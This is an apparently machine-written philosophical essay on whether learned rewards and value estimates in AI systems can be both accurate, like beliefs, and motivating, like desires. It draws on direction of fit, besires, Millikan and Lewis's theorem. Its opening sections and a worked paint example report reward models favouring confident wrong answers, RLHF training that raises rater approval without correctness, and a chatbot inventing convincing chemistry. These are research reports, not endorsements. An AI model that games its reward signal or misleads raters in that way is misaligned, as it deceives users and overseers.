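# Whether learned rewards and goals in AI systems can be accurate or inaccurate while also driving behaviour

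## Background on rewards, values, beliefs and desires

Many AI systems are trained by scoring what they do and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. During training, the system, or a second network that works alongside it, acquires internal states that evaluate things. Examples include an estimate that a chess position is promising, a mark for a draft answer, and a pattern of activity that separates the tasks a chatbot tends to pick from those it tends to avoid. Philosophers usually divide human mental states into beliefs, which can be true or false, and desires, which move people to act. The evaluative states of a trained network look as if they might be both, and whether they are is a question for the philosophy of mind as much as for machine learning.

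Suppose a language model gets a question wrong and states its confidence as nine out of ten. A second network that grades answers scores this reply higher than the same wrong reply with a confidence of two. Training the language model to get high scores then leads it to give more confident wrong answers. The grading network might be mistaken about the answer, or it might just prefer confidence, in which case it differs from its designers but isn't mistaken about anything.

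Cases like this occur in practice. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested two publicly available models that can grade answers. They used a standard set of answer pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and attached random confidence ratings to the answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in the rating, the copy with the higher rating consistently scored higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a rating of 0 to 3 and the worse one had a rating of 7 to 10, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings.

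The bias also affected how trained models behaved. When Leng and colleagues trained language models against an ordinary grading network, the models generally became more accurate, but their stated confidence became a poorer guide to when they were right. Stated confidence tracked accuracy better when the researchers used the same training questions but adjusted the grading network to give confident bad answers lower scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) was 6.44 points lower than under ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

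It is less clear that the grading network was inaccurate. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters had a similar bias against hedging but no preference for emphasis, since emphatic phrases appeared slightly more often in the texts they rejected (2.95%) than in the texts they chose (2.72%). A network that has accurately learned its raters' habits has made no error about the raters, even if they misjudge the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human feedback raised human approval by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely changed.

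### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and error. The system's policy is the part that turns what it observes into actions or outputs. After an action, the training process produces a number, the reward, and uses it to adjust the policy. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at human level. DQN observed the pixels on the screen, its actions were the moves available to a player with a joystick, and its reward was the game score. It was never told which move was right, unlike the image classifier AlexNet, which was given the correct label after every guess in training.

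Reward on its own is shortsighted. A move may earn nothing now and yet be the only way to reach the part of the game where the points are. So the quantity that matters is the return, the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return.

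The system has to estimate the return because it cannot observe it in advance. A value function (or critic) is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation, written V(s), or from taking a particular action in that situation, written Q(s, a). Training revises the estimate as rewards come in. The expected return also depends on what the policy will do next, so the correct value of the same chess position can be high for a strong player and low for a weak one. DQN's Q estimates were predictions about future score, and they also determined its behaviour, because it took the action with the highest estimate.

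Atari games come with a score but helpful answers don't, so developers of language models derive one from human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an introductory book on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it follows instructions reasonably well. They then collect human judgments, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, a network that learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Finally, they run reinforcement learning on the language model, with the reward model's scores as the reward. The grading network in the confidence case is a reward model. Many systems of this kind also train a value function. The reward model grades the finished answer, while the value function estimates, partway through an answer, how well the rest will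 score.

### Four things called "the goal"

Writers on AI often speak of a system's goal without saying which of several things they have in mind.

- The reward signal is the stream of numbers that the training process actually delivers. For DQN it was the game score, and for a chatbot it is the output of the reward model.
- The learned estimate is a network's own approximation of how much reward something will bring or deserves. Value functions are the clearest example.
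- The goal the policy pursues is whatever its behaviour works towards, including in circumstances that training never covered.
- The intended goal is what the designers wanted when they chose the reward.

The distinction between the reward signal and the learned estimate is less clear in training from human feedback, because the reward model estimates what raters would prefer and its outputs then serve as the reward for the policy.

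In the confidence case, the designers wanted correct answers with honest statements of doubt, but the reward signal gave high scores to confident answers. A value function that predicted high scores for confident answers would therefore have been accurate. The policy came to produce confident answers, but that alone does not show whether it works towards approval, works towards high scores, or has no goal and has only learned a habit of sounding confident.

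A system may have no goal. Butlin distinguishes having a goal from having a function. The heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but it doesn't pursue anything. He thinks the same is true of AlexNet, whose function is to classify images. Its outputs don't affect its later inputs, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Reinforcement learners can, because their training selects actions partly for the later rewards those actions make possible, and Butlin takes this to be enough for minimal agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and discusses systems that search ahead using a model of their environment, which he thinks may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Neither argument shows that the goal a policy pursues is the one its reward signal defines.

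### Beliefs, desires and the shopping list

Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes a subject takes to a claim about how things are or might be. Someone who believes it is raining and someone who wants it to rain have different attitudes to the same claim. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who study AI systems need to know the attitude as well as the claim. A system that represents a war as having broken out is very different from one that has the war as its goal. Both attitudes have numerical versions, credence (degree of belief) and utility (roughly, degree of desire). A credence of 0.25 always means one chance in four, but Chalmers notes that degrees of desire have no obvious absolute scale and may be only an order of preference.

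A belief has correctness conditions, which must hold for it to be accurate. The belief that it is raining, for example, is correct if it is raining. A desire has motivational force, meaning that it moves its owner towards some options and away from others. The usual explanation of the difference goes back to a story Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957, quoted in Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words on them. But if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, and nothing else has gone wrong, the mistake is in what the shopper did, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts how the two would fix a mismatch, with the detective changing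 his list and the shopper changing what is in the basket.

Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The detective's record is like a belief in that it should change to match the world, while the shopper's list is like a desire in that the world should change to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the distinction to classify other attitudes too, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

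A desire can therefore go unsatisfied without being mistaken. If a man wants eggs and comes home without them, it would be odd to tell him that his desire was false. If he wanted them for a cake that needs no eggs, his mistake is in his belief about the recipe. If the grading network's high score for a confident falsehood is like an item on the shopper's list, the designers can dislike the score and replace the network, but they cannot say that the score is inaccurate.

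In simple machines, it is easy to tell a representation of how things are from a goal. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. The reading can be inaccurate, but the setting can't be, even if the room never reaches 70 degrees. An engineer built the sensor and the dial as separate parts and can identify each. Nobody labels the parts of a trained network in this way, and a value estimate like DQN's seems to resemble both a representation and a goal. Training corrects the estimate when it fails to match the rewards received, as the detective corrects his record, and the policy acts on it, as the shopper acts on his list.

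Direction of fit is a metaphor, and attempts to turn it into a definition have met serious objections. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed a causal test. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when its owner has a perception to the contrary, while a desire that it be so tends to survive the perception and to dispose its owner to bring the thing about. Sobel and Copp reply with the example of a driver on a hot, dry road who sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Only a perception that the driver accepts would shift the belief, and accepting a perception already involves believing something, so the test relies on the notion it was meant to explain. They also describe a fan who sincerely wants the 49ers to win but whose desire disappears whenever the team starts losing. Another version defines beliefs and desires by how they ought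 to respond to the world, rather than how they do. Sobel and Copp object that this assumes a prior grasp of the difference between being true and being satisfied. Applying the causal test to a network raises the same difficulty, because one has to say what would count as the network registering contrary evidence before asking whether a state gives way to it. These objections count against direction of fit as a definition, but much less against using it as a rough guide to what to look for.

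The guide is also useful for thinking about the probability a language model gives to an answer. According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a well-calibrated model trained on examples gives each output a probability proportional to how often such outputs occur in the data. Reinforcement learning instead shifts probability towards outputs that get more reward, and repeated updates can turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty. The paper gives this as the reason reward-trained models tend to be overconfident. In Anscombe's terms, the probability starts out close to the detective's record and moves towards the shopper's list, although it is still a probability assigned to the same answer.

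### Looking inside a network

Researchers study what a network's states do by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Its weights are the stored numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network is in use. Chalmers compares activations to thoughts active at a given moment, and weights to standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

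A probe is a simple model that predicts some property from a network's activations. To build the most common kind, a researcher treats the activations at one point in the network as a list of numbers x, and looks for weights w and a constant b such that w·x + b predicts the property. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, builds its probe from the difference between the average activations for programs that pass their tests and the average for programs that fail. This difference is a direction in the space of activations, and how far a new program's activations lie along it serves as a score for whether the program is correct.

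In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the network is running, so that x becomes x + cw, and checks whether the output changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods to look for an evaluative representation, a state that represents how good or favourable something is rather than its other properties. Such a state would represent an ice cream as good, for example, but not as cold.

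A successful probe does not guarantee successful steering. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable direction may be present in the activations but have no causal connection to the output. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* mentions a case from Roy and colleagues in which directions taken from probes detected signs that a language model was making things up, but steering with them failed to correct it.

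### Three questions in one

The puzzle about the grading network therefore divides into three questions. One is whether the state has correctness conditions, meaning conditions that must hold for the high score to count as accurate. If it does, the score might have to match the truth of the answer, the raters' verdict or something else. A probe can help with this question only after someone has settled what the state is supposed to match.

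Another question is whether the state drives behaviour. The experiment by Leng and colleagues gives good evidence that the reward model does, since training with a different reward model produced language models that behaved differently. But this influence comes through training, and the reward model need not be running when the finished chatbot talks to a user, whereas DQN used its value estimates at every move.

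The remaining question is whether a single state can be accurate or inaccurate and also drive behaviour. Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a besire, and many of them doubt that any exist. A network might hold an accurate estimate in one state and be driven to act by another, much as a thermostat has a sensor that measures the temperature and a separate dial that sets the target. If the two states usually changed together, the network would ordinarily behave just like one with a single state in both roles, and only an experiment that changed one state without the other could tell the two networks apart.

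## Whether one mental state can be both accurate and motivating

Much of the doubt about besires goes back to an argument by Michael Smith, who defends the Humean view of motivation. The view is named after David Hume, who wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". It holds that a belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. A man who believes that there is coffee in the kitchen may go in because he likes coffee, or stay out because the smell makes him ill, so the belief alone explains neither choice. The desire can be mild. David Lewis points out in *Desire as belief II* (1996) that Hume counted some passions as calm, and a quiet preference for the better candidate would be enough to explain how someone votes.

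### Smith's argument and its critics

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, assumes that anyone with a motivating reason has a goal. A goal is a state that the world must fit, like the shopper's list. Smith holds that desire is the only state of that kind, so every motivating reason includes a desire. The obvious objection is that some beliefs have a desire's direction of fit as well as their own. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, quotes Smith's reply that such a state would be "plain incoherent".

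His reason comes from his causal test for telling beliefs from desires. Suppose a woman has a single mental state, with the content that the door is shut, that is both a belief and a desire. She then sees that the door is open. The state should now tend to vanish because it is a belief, but it should also tend to persist and move her to close the door because it is a desire, and no state can tend to do both.

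Bromwich accepts this but replies that a double state can have two contents. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if he had a decisive reason to think otherwise, but the belief disposes him to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. Similarly, the woman's state might represent it as true that closing the door would be good, and also represent closing the door as something to do. Seeing that the door is open gives her no evidence against the claim that closing it would be good. If she learned that the room was filling with gas, she would give up that claim, and if the state is a single one, she would also lose her urge to close the door.

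Giving the state two contents answers the charge of incoherence, though it doesn't show that any such states exist.

According to Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986. Besires have mainly been used to explain moral judgement. The judgement that one ought to return a lost wallet looks like a belief, since people can be wrong about such things, and it also seems to move the person who makes it. This conflicts with the view that only desires move people and no belief guarantees a desire. A besire would remove the conflict, provided that it really is one state. Edwards cites Nick Zangwill's condition that a belief plus a desire does not count as a besire if either could occur without the other.

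Smith thinks a person can believe that something is worth doing without being motivated to do it, as seems to happen in depression. A depressed man may say, apparently sincerely, that he ought to call a friend, yet feel no motivation to call. If that description is right, depression is a natural experiment that removes the motivation and leaves the belief. Bromwich replies that Smith assumes the belief remains, when we can observe only that depressed people say they hold it. She also cites clinical studies that found distorted thinking in depression as well as low motivation. This weakens Smith's case, but a general tendency towards gloomy thoughts doesn't show that this man fails to believe he ought to call. Settling the question would require a measure of his belief that doesn't depend on what he says or does.

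Edwards offers besire theorists a way to avoid the problem by defining a besire in terms of what it can explain. A besire must then be able to explain motivation but need not motivate every time, so depression is not a counterexample. However, a state that sometimes fails to motivate looks more like an ordinary belief with a desire that usually accompanies it.

Bromwich makes the stronger claim that all beliefs can motivate. In her example, Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. Yet she shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew this, draws no conclusions from it, and isn't surprised to read the opposite. It is hard to make sense of the claim that Margot believes it. The example supports the idea that believing something involves being disposed to act as if it were true. A Humean can agree, because what counts as acting as if turtles are endangered depends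 on what one wants for turtles.

States such as hopes and wishes also seem to have the shopper's direction of fit, which creates a difficulty for Smith, so he widens his claim from desires to "pro-attitudes". According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the danger is that the claim becomes trivial, because if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action involves one. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit replies that Smith neither identified the central issue nor gave arguments that would settle it. Smith, looking back on his later book about the problem, remains convinced that Hume was right about motivation.

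### Signals that describe and direct

Moral judgement may be a poor place to look for double states, because adult humans have so many beliefs and desires that what looks like one double state could be a belief and a desire working together. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, looks at simpler creatures. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come to her. Millikan argues that the call both describes a situation (roughly, "here's food now") and directs the chicks (roughly, "come here now and eat"). She calls such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

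Her argument depends on a theory of function. The proper function of a kind of thing is, roughly, what past things of that kind did that explains why the kind keeps being reproduced. A thing may fail to perform its function most of the time, as when an eyeblink reflex goes off uselessly on many occasions for each time it keeps something out of the eye. A representation is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. It is descriptive if, when it guides those mechanisms, they can do their own jobs properly only if some condition holds. The hen's call is both, because its function is to bring the chicks to the food, and it can get them fed only if there is food. The call is therefore false if there is no food, and it is not obeyed if the chicks stay where they are.

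The honey bee's dance also indicates both where the nectar is and where to go. In both the call and the dance, the two contents differ in the way Bromwich's reply to Smith requires. But Millikan denies that such a signal is just a description joined to an instruction. A creature with a pure description, such as a belief that there is food over there, has to combine it with a goal and work out what to do. She thinks it reasonable to suppose that a chick skips this inference, because the call connects directly with its movement. On her account, such double representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires, and creatures need more elaborate minds to use beliefs and desires separately.

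She also finds double representations in people. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence both reports the end of the meeting and ends it. People's intentions probably direct what they do and also describe their future, so that they can plan around it.

Whether a state both describes and directs depends largely on how many uses a creature has for it. There is evidence that a honeybee's dance causes other bees to mark the nectar's position on an internal map. Millikan counts this mark as both a description and a directive, assuming that bees use it only to fly there and collect nectar. If they could also use it to avoid a crowded patch or find their way home, it would look more like a plain description that could serve different goals.

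Millikan's theory may make double states too common. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* argues that if simple representations are double, the core claims of function-based theories of content imply that all representations are. Calling a state double would then no longer distinguish a bee's dance from a belief about Paris. A defender can answer that the contrast between the chick and a creature that reasons about food is real whichever theory of content is right. Ward (2026) would attribute directive representations much more sparingly, only where a state's contribution to an outcome doesn't depend on one particular behaviour.

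### Desires that can be mistaken

Another way to argue that one state can be both accurate and motivating is to claim that desires themselves can be right or wrong. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on desire, Lauria and Deonna (2017) contrast the common view that a desire is a disposition to act with an older view that it is a positive evaluation. They describe Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he comes across, though he doesn't want to hear music and sees nothing good in having radios on. Quinn's intuition is that this man doesn't desire to turn on radios. If so, a disposition to act is not enough for desire, and wanting something involves seeing some good in it, an idea philosophers call the guise of the good.

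A desire can then fall short in two ways. Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, uses the example of wanting a big piece of cake. The desire is satisfied if you get the cake, whether or not having it is good. But if wanting the cake involves representing it as good, and it isn't, then something is wrong with the desire even if you get the cake. Similarly, Anscombe's shopper could bring home exactly the eggs he wanted and still have been mistaken in wanting them.

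Philosophers disagree about how desire involves goodness. Some hold that to want cake is to represent having cake as good, so that goodness is part of what the person represents. Sergio Tenenbaum instead places goodness in the attitude. He thinks that wanting something is a way of holding it to be good without a further thought about goodness, just as someone who believes that grass is green takes it to be true without a further thought about truth. Grzankowski argues that the usual arguments don't decide between these views but that evidence could. If Tenenbaum is right, someone looking inside a mind or a machine may find no separate representation of goodness, only a distinctive way of treating the representation of cake.

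In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory holds that a desire to do something is a belief that you have a reason to do it, meaning that something counts in its favour. This would explain why desires respond to evidence. For example, if you want to vote Conservative, someone might rationally talk you out of it by showing that there are no good reasons to. Like Bromwich, Gregory avoids Smith's contradiction by giving the state two contents. It represents as true that you have a reason to act, and it represents the action as something to be made true.

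Gregory answers the apparent counterexample of hunger, which comes over people whatever they think they have reason to do, by separating the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast can feel hungry without wanting to eat, and a polite guest can want to eat despite having no such feeling. He also considers Sally, who knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking but carries on. He thinks she does want to stop, which is why her situation is frustrating, but that the desire fails to motivate her. He thinks desire has the power to motivate, just as beer has the power to make people drunk, even though neither always has that effect. This describes Sally reasonably well, but it means that, on his view, desires have motivational force only as a power that other conditions can block. He and Smith may therefore disagree more about what to call Sally's mental state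 than about what is happening in her head.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) gives desires correctness conditions without requiring beliefs about reasons, which makes his account easier to apply to animals. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant side of feelings such as pain, fear and joy. Carruthers describes it as a common scale on which people and other animals compare options. Imagining the outcome of an action produces some pleasure or displeasure, and people generally choose the option that feels best. Valence also drives learning. When an outcome is more pleasant than expected, an error signal raises the value the brain attaches to outcomes of that kind.

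Carruthers holds that valence represents adaptive value, which is roughly how good or bad something is for the organism in evolutionary terms. He argues that valence reliably carries information about adaptive value, and that this explains how it came to have a stable role in choice and learning. On standard theories of representation in cognitive science, meeting these conditions is enough for valence to represent adaptive value, and sometimes to misrepresent it. For example, the pleasant taste of a poisonous berry would misrepresent the berry's adaptive value. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, Carruthers applies this to desire, which he takes to be a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. On this account, desires have correctness conditions, as beliefs do.

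Carruthers does not conclude that desires are besires, because he denies that their valence has the shopper's direction of fit. Valence contributes to a calculation of expected value, and the world has to match the resulting intention. He makes an exception for the automatic urge to act that comes with a desire, but he thinks the urge affects decisions only indirectly, because holding it back is unpleasant. On this account, the part of a desire that can be accurate influences action through an intermediate step. Whether Carruthers has found a single state with both features depends on whether that influence counts as motivational force. If a state must motivate action directly, he has divided the features between two states.

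The imperativists Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, whose view Carruthers discusses at length, hold that pleasure is an instruction with the content "more of me!", where "me" is the pleasant experience, and that displeasure is the instruction "less of me!". An instruction can be strong or weak, and a person can follow or resist it, but it can't be inaccurate. The view is attractive because it explains why pain moves people. If pain only represented something as bad, one might still ask why anyone would act on it.

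Carruthers replies that both sides need valence to influence decisions, and that competing estimates of value can explain a choice as well as competing commands can. He also objects that imperativists leave out the information that valence carries. To account for it, they would at least have to say that valence is a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes and commands. This is his strongest point against them, but it supports the pushmi-pullyu view as much as his own, and on that view pleasure could be inaccurate and also motivate directly.

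All of these accounts assume that feelings or desires represent value. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, doubt that anyone has shown this for emotions. They discuss bacteria containing tiny magnetic structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field, so that the bacteria swim down towards the oxygen-poor water they need. A mechanical account of the magnets and the bacterium's movement explains where it goes. Deciding whether the alignment represents magnetic north, oxygen-poor water or safety adds nothing to that explanation. Schroeter and colleagues conclude that a state has accuracy conditions of its own only if those conditions help explain what the creature does.

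Their test is hard for the hen's call to pass, and it should also be applied to Carruthers's account. His best answer is evaluative learning, in which the system compares what it expected with what it got and corrects the difference. The natural description of this process as correcting an estimate is justified only if it matters which quantity is being estimated, and a correlation with adaptive value doesn't show that it does.

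### Lewis's theorem

In papers from 1988 and 1996, Lewis used decision theory to turn the idea that desires are beliefs about goodness into an equation, which he argued leads to contradiction. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote him as saying that it makes no difference whether one speaks of beliefs with a necessary connection to desires or of states "being at once beliefs and desires". If he is right, the result also counts against besires.

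Write C(A) for a person's credence in a proposition A, and V(A) for how much she wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis uses a version of decision theory in which V(A) is an average over the different ways A could come true:

V(A) = Σ V(Aᵢ) C(Aᵢ | A)

The weight C(Aᵢ | A) is her credence in one of those ways, given that A is true. For example, how much she wants a picnic depends on how good a dry picnic and a wet picnic would be, and on how likely she thinks each is if there is a picnic.

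Let Å be the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that V(A) = C(Å) for every proposition A and every set of credences that a rational person could have. The simpler proof, from 1996, is as follows.

1. The thesis must still hold after she learns that A is true. Her credence in Å is then C(Å | A), so her desire for A must equal C(Å | A).
2. Learning A doesn't change how much she wants A. The weights in the average were already conditional on A, so they stay the same. Philosophers call this invariance.
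3. Her desire for A was C(Å) before she learned A and is C(Å | A) afterwards, and it hasn't changed. So C(Å) = C(Å | A), which means that A and its goodness must be probabilistically independent.
4. This must remain true whatever she learns, and it doesn't.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in A, the proposition that Ann gets a certain job, and a credence of 0.4 that her getting it would be good, and treats the two as independent. A reliable friend then says that either Ann gets the job or it would be good if she did.

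| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the job, and it is good | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Ann gets the job, and it isn't good | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Ann doesn't get the job, but it would be good | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Ann doesn't get the job, and it wouldn't be good | 0.30 | 0 |

The friend's remark rules out the last possibility, and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. The credence that the job would be good for Ann to get is now 0.57. But the credence that it would be good given that she gets it is still 0.4, because the two possibilities in which she gets it have kept their ratio of two to three. For the same reason, the averaging rule leaves the desire at 0.4, whereas the desire-as-belief thesis requires it to be 0.57.

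Hájek and Pettit point out that requiring only near-equality doesn't help, because the two credences can differ widely and either can be the larger. If the friend had said instead that Ann gets the job only if it is good, credence in its goodness would again be 0.57, but it would be 1 given that she gets the job. A person who insisted on the thesis could not learn from ordinary evidence.

### Replies to the theorem

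The least costly reply is to drop the equation and keep the connection between desire and goodness. Huw Price proposed in 1989 that desire for A should match credence in A's goodness on the supposition that A is true, or C(Å | A). In Ann's case, that stays at 0.4 along with the desire. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person wants things to the extent of their expected goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. One can write his proposal as

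V(A) = Σ g × C(A has goodness g | A)

where g runs over the possible amounts of goodness. This also fixes a problem that has nothing to do with updating. Someone can be certain that a biscuit would be slightly good, and an equation between desire and credence would make her want it as much as anything could be wanted. Expected goodness separates how good something is from how sure she is about it.

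Broome thinks that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept his version. That makes it safe, but it also means we can't use it to decide between them. An anti-Humean can say that the expectation is the desire, while a Humean can say that the person has a basic desire for what is good and separate beliefs about where to find it.

Other replies stay closer to the original thesis. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result and suggest ways around it. One is to say that it applies only to hyper-idealised reasoners. Another is to adopt causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what A would bring about rather than by what A is evidence for, so the averaging rule in the proof would no longer apply. Lewis preferred causal decision theory as a guide to action, but Hájek and Pettit explain that he thought the evidential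 version adequate for measuring desirability. Winning a million dollars is desirable even for someone who can do nothing to bring it about.

In their own reply, Hájek and Pettit question the proof's assumption that Å is the same proposition before and after the person learns something. If "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", its content depends on the state of mind of whoever thinks it, so a change in credence can also change the content. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it "too easy", since one can always find some proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that respectable ethical theories already work this way. In some, the right act for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness according to her credences, so what is right for her varies with them. The usual objection is that two people who disagree about what is good would only be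 reporting different attitudes. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the equation but restrict what it covers. They divide each possible world into non-evaluative facts, such as who gets which job, and evaluative facts, such as what is good. If a person's credences about the two are independent, and she only ever learns non-evaluative facts, she can satisfy both the equation and invariance. The friend's remark about Ann is not a purely non-evaluative fact, because it links what happens with what is good. Bradley and List think invariance loses its appeal where such links exist. If Ann's getting the job is a sign that her getting it is good, news that she has got it ought to change how one feels about it.

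Their construction shows that the thesis is consistent for a thinker who never learns what is good from what happens, which excludes anyone who treats a reward as evidence of value. For such a learner, Bradley and List would give up invariance. There are independent grounds for doing so, since Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), show that invariance conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis used. Giving it up doesn't rescue the original thesis, though, because they also refute every version with only two levels of goodness, but not Broome's proposal, which has many.

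In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) says that most critics have accepted Lewis's proof and argued about its importance, but argues that the proof rests on a false assumption. Together, the replies leave Lewis with a narrower result than he wanted. A desire can't always equal a credence in one fixed proposition about goodness, but it can equal an expectation of goodness.

### Expected return and the theorem

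The debate about Lewis's theorem concerns people, but one can extend it to reinforcement learning. DQN's estimate Q(s, a) is conditional on the action, so it has the same form as Broome's expected goodness, with return in place of goodness. In a game where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and later rewards count in full, Q(s, a) estimates the probability of winning given the move.

Suppose, using the numbers from Ann's case, that there is a 0.5 chance that a player makes a certain move and an independent 0.4 chance that she wins. An observer who learns that she makes the move, wins, or does both should raise his credence in a win from 0.4 to 0.57. The probability of a win given the move is still 0.4, and so is the move's value. Nothing requires the observer's credence in a win to equal the move's value, so the theorem doesn't apply.

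The same objection would apply if someone identified the estimate with a credence in a fixed proposition, such as "this move is good". Hájek and Pettit recall that Lewis argued in 1976 that the probability of a conditional does not always equal the corresponding conditional probability. This raises a problem for what looks like a better candidate, "If she makes this move, she will win". A value estimate can avoid these problems if it counts as accurate when it matches the action's average return.

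Avoiding the contradiction doesn't settle whether the estimate motivates. An engineer could alter DQN to take the action with the lowest estimate. The estimates could still accurately predict the score each action would bring if the program then played as it did before the change, but they would now lead it to lose. A Humean will conclude that the estimate never motivated the program, and that the rule for choosing the highest number served as a desire for a high score. Millikan could reply that what a representation directs depends on the mechanisms that normally use it. Training a chick to run away from the food call, for example, would not show that the call had never been an instruction to come.

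## What a learned reward or goal state is supposed to match

If DQN's estimate is accurate when it matches the average return, its accuracy depends on which reward the return adds up. For an Atari game the choice hardly matters, because the designers wanted the program to raise the same score that trained it. A network that scores answers to questions is harder to judge, because its scores might have to match any of at least four things, and the same score can be right by one standard and badly wrong by another.

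### One score, four standards

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how long to leave a coat of paint before adding the next. The correct wait is four hours, as printed on the tin. The chatbot tells her to wait a full day and supports this with convincing but invented chemistry. A reward model scores the answer 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its developers trained it to predict the share of raters who approve of an answer, and nine in ten raters approve of this one. But the developers wanted the probability that an answer is correct. The woman loses most of a day but her wall comes out fine, and she would score the answer 0.6 if she knew all the facts.

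| What the score has to match | Correct score | Verdict on 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The training signal (the share of raters who approve) | 0.9 | Accurate |
| The designers' intended task (the probability that the answer is correct) | 0 | Almost as wrong as possible |
| The real preferences of the person concerned | 0.6 | Too high |
| The quantity the reward model itself is estimating | Depends on how it works | Open |

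If the reward model only reproduces approval, the last standard gives the same result as the first. But a system could treat approval as evidence of something else, such as correctness, and lower its score when it got better evidence. For that system, a score of 0.9 would be a mistake about what it was estimating.

Research on AI safety often settles by definition what a learned reward should match. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, uses "true reward" for the designer's preferences over outcomes. It assumes that the agent doesn't know this reward and instead optimises a proxy, an approximation that the designer supplies or the agent infers from the designer's choices. This is a sensible way to measure how much harm a bad proxy does, but it doesn't show that the proxy is inaccurate in the way a belief can be. A train timetable doesn't match the tides, but it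 isn't wrong about them. To say that a reward model has made a mistake, we need a reason to hold it to one standard rather than another.

### Content from training history

Many philosophers look for that reason in the past. In ancestral frogs, a certain kind of brain activity carried information about flies, and that information helped the frogs eat and breed. On this view, the same activity in a frog today represents a fly, so it misrepresents what is there if a pellet sets it off. Millikan's account of the hen's call is a view of this kind.

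For an AI system, training can take the place of natural selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, consider chatbots further trained to be factually accurate. Internal states that help a model give true answers persist through this training because they carry information that matters to success, which depends on how the world is. The paper suggests more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position of the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move.

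For the reward model, this approach seems to favour the training signal. Every adjustment to the network depended on whether raters approved, so on this reading the score of 0.9 was accurate. However, some state inside the network may have survived training because it tracked correctness, which usually earned approval. The frog's history is ambiguous in the same way, because flies and small dark moving specks went together in the ancestral pond. With a network, researchers can check the training records. If the data contained many persuasive falsehoods that raters liked, and training favoured states that gave those falsehoods high scores, the history supports approval over truth. If the data contained almost none, the history leaves the question open for answers like the one about paint.

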